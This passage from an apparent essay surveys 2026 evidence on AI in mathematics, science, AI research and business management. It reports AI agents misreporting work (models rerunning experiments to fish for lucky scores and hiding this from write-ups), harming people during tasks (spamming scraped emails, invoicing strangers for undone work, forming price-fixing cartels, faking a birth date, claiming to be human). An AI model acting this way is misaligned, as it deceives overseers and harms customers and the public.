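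The work took about six weeks and started from one of OpenAI's October results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Strictly speaking, a mathematician and a program met Shannon's goal together.

Hardly anyone can follow the argument yet. An expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, became public on the day of the announcement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's draft. The machine-checked proof was therefore more reliable than the human one, though much harder to read.

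### How much of the job machines can do

The best AI systems are now better than nearly everyone at proving theorems. However, companies announce their successes, and outsiders don't know how many problems the same systems failed to solve. The famous problems AI solved might just have been the ones that suited it. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a test for decades before a machine solved it, so nobody picked it afterwards.

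People still chose nearly all the big targets. Sumner picked the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI went after Navier-Stokes because of a rumour about two mathematicians. AM was almost the reverse, since it chose its own questions but couldn't prove anything. Claude did choose a problem in August, when it failed at the one it had been given and found a related one it could solve. But none of the 2026 results tested whether AI can decide what a field should work on for the next ten years.

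It is harder to judge whether AI can build new theories. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March 2026 interview in which Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof supplied new links. The full proof might contain a new type of mathematics, but in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote only that on a very first look it seemed to draw on the full power of existing theories, and that he expected it to take some time to digest. The new approach to Navier-Stokes came from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called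 them the heroes of the story.

The systems have been weakest at explanation. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". A formal proof doesn't necessarily help, because the Lean code and the written argument can be different proofs. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this happened with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. But this weakness may not last long. By 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had used AI to write a readable proof of a stronger theorem about the Euler equations.

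Explanation matters because a proof is often worth more than the fact it establishes. Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis, for example. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier-Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. This need for explanation is the main difference between mathematics and chess, although *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." Deep Blue only had to win, but a proof that mathematicians can't learn anything from leaves part of the work undone.

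Someone also has to take responsibility for the work. David Holmes, who co-wrote a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta that an author's traditional roles include having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions about the work. He thinks a language model can't fill all of these roles. It can clearly fill the first two and could probably answer questions. But responsibility depends on whom other people are willing to hold to account, and a more capable model wouldn't change that.

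### What is still open

After the Riemann proof, four of the seven problems for which the Clay Institute offered $1 million each in 2000 remained unsolved. One of them, P versus NP, was still open in early December. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check even when the grid is very large, but nobody knows a fast way to solve one that size.

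Finding proofs is a problem of this kind, since Lean can check a long proof far faster than anyone can think of it. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how long a machine would need to find out whether a statement has a proof of a given length. He thought that if the time grew only in proportion to the length, or to its square, machines could completely take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, in which case no fast method always works. Machines could still find many of the proofs people want, but they would have to guess where to look, as mathematicians do, and they would miss some short proofs.

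## Science, and research on AI itself

A computer can check a proof, but science usually requires someone to measure something. The first well-known programs for scientific discovery looked for laws in measurements that people had already made. The most famous were the BACON programs, which Pat Langley began at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s and developed with Gary Bradshaw and Herbert Simon.

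### Kepler's law from a table of numbers

BACON compared columns of numbers using three main rules, with no built-in knowledge of astronomy. If a quantity was the same in every row, the program reported it as a law. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them.

Three planets are enough to show how these rules lead to Kepler's third law. The distances from the Sun (D) are in multiples of the Earth's distance, and the periods (P), the times the planets take to go round, are in years:

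| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.0004 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.0010 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is almost exactly 1 for all three planets. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law.

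The programmers had to decide how much variation BACON should ignore. With a limit of 1 per cent, the program finds Kepler's law. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, it rejects Jupiter's value and keeps searching. Jupiter's small excess is at least partly real, because in Newton's version of the law a planet's own mass matters slightly, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. A program that treats the excess as noise therefore discards a clue to Newton's law.

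In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had done the hard part before BACON started, by picking the two columns of data that mattered. A computer could have found those two among ten columns by trying all 45 pairs. But someone first had to work out each planet's distance from the Sun, which nobody can read off an instrument. Tycho Brahe, whose observations Kepler used, measured angles in the sky. Kepler could turn them into these distances only because he already believed that the planets go round the Sun.

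Simon answered that BACON modelled one part of discovery, and that Kepler had also worked from somebody else's data. Other programs could model other parts. In the 1980s he and Deepak Kulkarni wrote KEKADA, which chose which experiment to do next in a reconstruction of how Hans Krebs worked out the way the body makes urea. Simon and Yulin Qin also gave BACON's task to 14 volunteers, showing them the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers were, and four found the law.

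That result supports Simon's view that finding the formula takes no special genius, but it supports his critics at least as much. Kepler had wanted a relation between distance and period since the 1590s and didn't find this one until 1618. If ordinary people can do the arithmetic in one sitting, he must have spent most of that time on something else.

### Problems with a known answer

Once somebody has chosen the question, current systems can do far more than BACON could. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. Many contributors changed a problem from one of their own recent papers so that nobody could look up or guess the answer. One example moves a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day for it, and other experts would have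 needed several days.

GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run its own code, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34, and the two models with downloadable weights got 27 and 21. On the black-hole problem, two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web access, Astra and Opus each got 46, so they must have memorised a good deal of the physics literature. The researchers at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems, but then found that the mistakes were in the specialists' solutions.

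Each agent took the test only once, and some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked. Neither weakness could explain a score of 49. The one problem that no model solved resembles BACON's task, since it gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. But the solution depends partly on a play on words in the question, so the failure is weak evidence that models are bad at finding laws.

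In medicine, AI has been compared directly with people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for physicians.

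DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, which runs one language model in five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would help tell them apart. The third argues against the others' current conclusion, the fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning. In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an old stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

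Simon described medical expert systems in the 1980s as keeping a list of diseases and ordering the tests that best separate them. MAI-DxO does the same, but nobody had to write down the symptoms of diseases such as scurvy for it.

The gap between the system's 83% and the physicians' 36% is less impressive than it sounds, because the physicians were generalists and a hospital would normally send cases this hard to a specialist. The benchmark also used published cases, which medical journals choose because they are instructive, and which have settled answers that a real patient's case may lack. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do any better. Microsoft is planning a hospital study. The emergency cases are probably a better guide, and the system still had a large lead on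 them.

### Running the experiment

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 used results from a real laboratory, rather than from a file as MAI-DxO does. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and used it to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extracts instead of in living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each one produced, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost of making a gram of a standard test protein had fallen from $698, the previous best, to $422.

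People had chosen the goal and the protein, and they still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. The problem also suited the method unusually well because the robots could test thousands of recipes at once and each recipe got a clear score, a bit like AlphaZero's practice games. A drug trial that follows patients for five years can't produce results that often, however quickly a model generates the next idea.

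### Choosing the question

Chandra and colleagues don't conclude from their test that AI can do physics research unaided. Before there is anything like a TheoPhysEval problem to solve, a physicist has to build a theory, ask the right questions about it and turn one of those questions into a calculation. In their experience, agents that invent problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. They also find agents bad at switching from a problem that proves too hard to an easier one that is still interesting, as a good researcher would. They admit they haven't measured any of this. Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function is a counterexample to their claim about switching to easier problems.

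An agent's ability to choose research questions is hard to measure. If an agent picks its own topic and writes a poor paper, the idea may have been bad, or the agent may have carried it out badly. *Into the Unknown* (2026) has an existing paper's author supply the direction, so the result depends only on how well the agent follows it. This makes the test fairer, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have found the direction itself.

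### An agent left alone with an AI research project

AI research is the most important science for the larger predictions, because the research feedback in Solomonoff's model can't start until a machine can do a researcher's work.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test that Epoch AI designed to answer that question. Researchers had recently invented SDPO, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. At equal running times, and excluding gains from breaking the task's limits, it achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

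Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Somebody would have to check every result, which reduces the saving from using an agent.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 couldn't match SDPO, even though their training data probably included the paper. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. The difficulty of inventing SDPO from scratch therefore doesn't fully explain their results. The models lacked something besides the idea, although one method is weak evidence about research in general.

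In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus money for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the two papers it produced and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

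The agent started with ideas much like the authors' own. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented these as findings. In both projects it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course again, though it finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

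The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote "AI as Normal Technology", so the result suits their views. Still, I doubt that bias would lower a good paper's score to 1 out of 6. Anonymous peer review isn't obviously better. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

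Both tests used models that were out of date by December. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested newer models on 45 AI research tasks. They scored each agent by the percentage of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score that it closed. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra, which is about ten weeks older, averaged between 25 and 26 per cent. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent.

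These percentages measure progress towards perfection, which may be impossible for people and machines alike, so they don't show how the two compare. One measure, "loss", is how badly a model predicts text. No model could get it to zero, because nobody can predict every next word. An agent that cut a loss of 3.00 to 2.81 would close only about 6 per cent of the gap to zero, but that could still be a real advance. RSI Bench is more useful for comparing models with each other than for judging how close they are to replacing a researcher.

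### Researchers with better tools

People who use AI in their research seem to be getting faster, however. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a small randomised trial in which people spent up to eight hours making a training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The trial covered only one task, which had a clear score.

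METR also spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, these figures imply that progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace. The estimate of the overall pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the evaluators reached their conclusions.

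Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice its fastest earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives the best reason for doubt in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's findings came out. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and this might be because it adopted the same technique later. The public evidence doesn't rule this out, though METR's interviews and staff surveys may.

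### OpenAI's falling loss

The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. The usual measure of how well it predicts is the loss, or log-perplexity, where lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

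In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

AI may have helped, but the curve doesn't show how much. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept having ideas and it kept acquiring computers. In early 2026 it solved the problem and used the accumulated ideas and computers all at once. A company can use up such a backlog only once, so if the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, the backlog will look like a much weaker explanation.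 If the decline slows again, research feedback will look much weaker instead.

A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In 2026, the loss seems to have broken its trend while two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note that tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

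### How all of this can be true

An agent can fail at a research project, a researcher can work nearly twice as fast, and a loss can fall seven times as fast, because these are different quantities. In Solomonoff's model, c is the number of researchers, human and machine, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and A is how much each researcher improves x in a year. Counting better software as part of x, the evidence fits roughly like this:

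| Evidence | What it measures in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye; Kirgis and colleagues | Whether a machine adds a whole researcher to c | Not by mid-2026 |
| METR's trial | How much a better tool raises A for a human researcher | 1.8 times, on one task |
| METR at Anthropic | The growth rate of x, very indirectly | About 2 times |
| Cotra and Denain | The combined effect of x and spending on one stage of training | About 7 times |

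Raising A is much less explosive than adding to c. Suppose machines do some share s of a researcher's work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If s is a half, research goes twice as fast, and buying more machines won't speed it up further, because the human half takes as long as before. Going ten times as fast requires machines to do 90 per cent of the work. In Solomonoff's model, with s at a half, computing power per dollar would double every two years instead of every four, and nothing would become infinite. The agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering, so the speedup depends on how much of the remaining judgement later models can take over.

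A one-off gain may not even last if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but researchers, computers and tools were all improving at the same time, which could easily hide them. Suppose the research needed for the same percentage gain grows by a factor of 1.4 each time x doubles (b = 0.5 in the earlier table). Once x has quadrupled, each such gain takes about twice as much research, so people working twice as fast are back to the original pace of improvement. To keep the doubled pace until then, they would have to work four times as fast as they did without machines, which means handing over three quarters of the job instead of half.

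## Management: can a machine run a company?

Managers decide what other people do with their time and their employer's money. A machine that replaced them would therefore come closer to economic control than one that wins at chess or proves theorems. Forecasts that computers would do managers' work are nearly as old as Simon and Newell's predictions about chess.

### The forecast for the 1980s

In *Management in the 1980's* (1958), the business professors Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler gave the name "information technology" to the combination of fast computers, mathematical methods for making decisions, and programs that imitated higher-level thinking. They argued that large firms had decentralised because nobody at headquarters could keep track of everything. Once computers could do that, they predicted, senior executives would take back decisions they had delegated. Programs would also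 take over much of middle managers' planning, as engineers with stopwatches had taken planning away from factory workers. A few middle managers would join the top group, and many others would lose status and pay.

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, Simon divided decisions into programmed and nonprogrammed. A decision is programmed if it comes up often and the firm has a set procedure for it. For example, a shop that sells 20 boxes a day and waits five days for deliveries might reorder whenever its stock falls to 130, which covers the wait and leaves 30 spare. A nonprogrammed decision, such as whether to start selling abroad, is new and important, and nobody has a procedure for it. Most decisions fall in between. Simon expected ordinary software to take over the programmed decisions. He expected heuristic programs, like those he and Newell were writing, to learn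 to handle the rest. He thought machines would be technically able to run a corporation by 1985.

He was right about programmed decisions, and DEC's expert system R1 is a good example. DEC sold computers in thousands of combinations, and orders often arrived with parts missing or parts that didn't fit together. From 1980, R1 checked each order, added whatever was missing and worked out where everything should go. It saved DEC a lot of money, although programmers had to change around half of its rules every year to keep up with new products. R1 had no part in deciding which products DEC should make or what to charge for them.

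Leavitt and Whisler's forecast was less accurate. They expected headquarters to take back authority from division heads, and middle management to shrink as a result. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 large American companies and found that the number of layers between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter between 1986 and 1998. This was roughly when Leavitt and Whisler had expected middle management to shrink, but division heads seemed to gain authority.

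### A shop in an office fridge

Nobody could really test machines on nonprogrammed decisions until language models could act as agents. In early 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

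Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99 per cent of its customers, Claudius said it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of the mistakes.

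Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and more tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. It also had a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and weeks with a loss became rare.

Cash, the boss, approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the business more than discounts did. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer turned part of a nonprogrammed job into a programmed one, and Anthropic thinks this helped far more than having a boss did.

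The agents still needed people to catch their mistakes. They were about to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

### An AI that supervises people

For a harder test in April 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and opening hours, and interviewed and hired the staff of Andon Market. It monitors the shop through security cameras. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

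They were right. By September Luna had $60,000 left and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate reporter whose visit is described in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop was empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. A human clerk stood at the counter, but the reporter had to order a soft drink from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard "Olipop" as "lollipop".

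Luna's record as a supervisor is mixed. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that Luna was a "decent manager", flexible when people needed time off. But Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He also sometimes ignored its instructions because following them would have left the sales floor unattended.

In August Luna recommended its first dismissal, of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at Andon Labs, which legally employs all the staff, then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so the case doesn't show that a machine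 had the authority to dismiss someone. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner, which suggests that a machine boss can be too slow to act as well as too harsh.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, secured a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed its limited memory, because old orders dropped out of the text the model could process. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found that in November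 the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the model often cost at least as much as the day's takings.

### Simulated chief executives

Testing models in real shops is slow and expensive, so researchers have also built simulated companies. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers, to run for 500 simulated days. Each model set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with business customers. It had to work out how satisfied customers were and what they would pay from cancellations, complaints and sales records.

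Each model had three attempts, and 25 of the 48 attempts ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any attempt with more money than they started with. In their best attempts, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two attempts.

A simple program with no language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the models. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, while each model had to learn the market during a single run.

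The scoring is also odd because it counts only the cash in the bank on the last day, so an agent can do well by winding the company down. In their best attempts, Sol and Opus 4.8 both lost all their customers well before the end. An owner would normally prefer Fable's result even if the cash were equal, because Fable still had paying customers.

Three months later, *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight AI-run companies in the same simulated market, each with $500,000. GPT-6 Astra came first with an average gain of about $117,000, followed by Sol with $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max with $8,000. A fixed-rule program came fourth of nine despite losing $47,000 on average. Of the 216 companies in the main experiment, 145 lost money, though only 16 went bankrupt.

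Models beat the fixed rules in September but not in June. Some of that difference must come from the simulators rather than from better models, because Sol took part in both tests and did worse than the rules in one and better in the other. Profit is also an incomplete measure of good management. When Sol replaced the fixed-rule program at the head of a company, that company did about $132,000 better, but its seven rivals together did about $221,000 worse. When Astra replaced it, both the company and its rivals did better.

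### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

The newest test, MMM-Bench (Andon Labs, December 2026), used real money and the strongest public models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had to invent and run five businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

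All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses from $18 to $503. By model, the results were:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little, though an agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten it. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers it could have served in time.

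Fable's result is more informative. It sold same-day funeral programmes and reports for building permits, mostly through two of its five businesses. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, while Faisal gives about 4 per cent as typical for businesses run by people. At that rate, with the same spending, Fable would have nearly broken even, with revenue of about $1,640 and costs of about $1,710. Those costs exclude running the model, which Andon Labs didn't publish a figure for and which could easily cost more than the losses in the table.

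An earlier trial had looser rules and went much worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it instead invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Most of the agents were idle more than half the time. Running the models cost about $2,800, more than their combined starting money.

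### Why a company is harder to run than a chess game

AlphaZero learned chess from millions of games with clear results. A manager gets far less information from each decision. Suppose the Stockholm café makes ten sales a day and a new menu would raise that to eleven. Daily sales vary by chance, typically by about three either way. Mona would have to run each menu for about 84 days to distinguish a difference of one sale a day from chance (at two standard errors). By then the season would have changed, and perhaps the competition too.

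Even when a company's results are known, they don't show whether its manager made the right decisions. If a shop loses money, the manager may have chosen badly, or nobody could have made a profit at that location. The owner can't rerun the same market with a different manager in the same company, as Yan and colleagues could in their simulation. This also makes it hard to train a model to manage real companies, since the trainer doesn't know which decisions to reward.

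Companies also have to deal with people who want to cheat them. Customers and suppliers can lie, whereas a chess opponent can make only legal moves. When an Anthropic employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the new boss, Claudius accepted the claim without evidence, and it later announced that another employee had been elected chief executive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded their version of Claudius to give away its entire stock. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, greater general intelligence might not be enough to solve the problem, since a clever manager can also be too generous.

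Trust limits what a manager can get done. Luna could give the clerk an instruction, but he could see that the coaster was an electrical cover and decide for himself whether to leave the sales floor. Staff more readily follow a manager whose past instructions have made sense, and lenders and suppliers also look at a person's record. A new agent has no record, and its developer may replace the model within months.

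The law requires somebody to be responsible. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows only humans to be directors. Andon Labs signed the lease for its shop and employs the staff, so the landlord or a worker can sue the company. In MMM-Bench, Fable, which has no date of birth, refused to enter a false one on a sign-up form. Neon twice made one up. These obstacles have little to do with ability, and a person could get round many of them by signing whatever the machine decided. That person would be responsible for the machine's decisions, and few people would accept that without checking at least the important ones.

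### How much the failures prove

Defenders of AI managers can fairly say that the trials have been short and involved little money. Hardly any business makes a profit in its first three days, and about a fifth of new American businesses close within a year. Nobody gave human founders the same $1,000 and 77 hours, so the losses in MMM-Bench don't show that people would have done better. The shop and the café have had longer, but they face high rents and wages, and many human owners would have failed in the same locations. In August, Luna was also using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much weaker model than the best available.

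Some failures don't fit this defence. Luna forgot its own attendance policy because months had passed, so a longer trial would have created more chances for the same kind of mistake. Mona bought too many rubber gloves, and with more capital it would probably have bought even more.

The stronger reply is that models are improving. Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises the company's account of the results. When work on the simulation started in late 2024, models struggled to carry out several actions in a row, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 treated its bank account as hacked and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human score, and later models kept setting records. By the end of 2025 the best models could run real vending machines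 at a profit. The current version of the simulation is also harder than the original, with added suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

A year after the office machine opened, Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He has an interest in that view because Andon Labs offers other people its software for running companies with AI. Improvement hasn't been steady. According to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 did worse than expected on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. Cartels can be very profitable, so a ranking by profit alone could reward a manager that exposes its owner to legal action.

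The vending machine is still the best evidence that models can learn this kind of work. Claudius went from selling at a loss to making a profit within a year, partly because of better models and partly because of better tools and procedures. But a vending machine has a few dozen products, no staff to supervise and customers in the same building. Running a shop is harder, and the agents doing it are still losing money.

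### Software that already manages people

These experiments lost small amounts of money, but software was already making a great many management decisions inside ordinary companies. In the early 1990s American Airlines estimated that programs deciding how many seats to sell at each fare had earned it $1.4 billion in three years. Uber's software chooses a driver for each trip and sets the fare. In 2019 The Verge published documents describing how Amazon's warehouse software measured each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, although Amazon said that supervisors could override it. In a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about 90 per cent of American firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

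Most of this software is much less sophisticated than Luna, but it works because the decisions are programmed in Simon's sense. Uber makes millions of similar pricing decisions, so it can test a small change on many trips and have an answer within days, while the café would need months. People also set the software's goals and deal with cases it can't handle.

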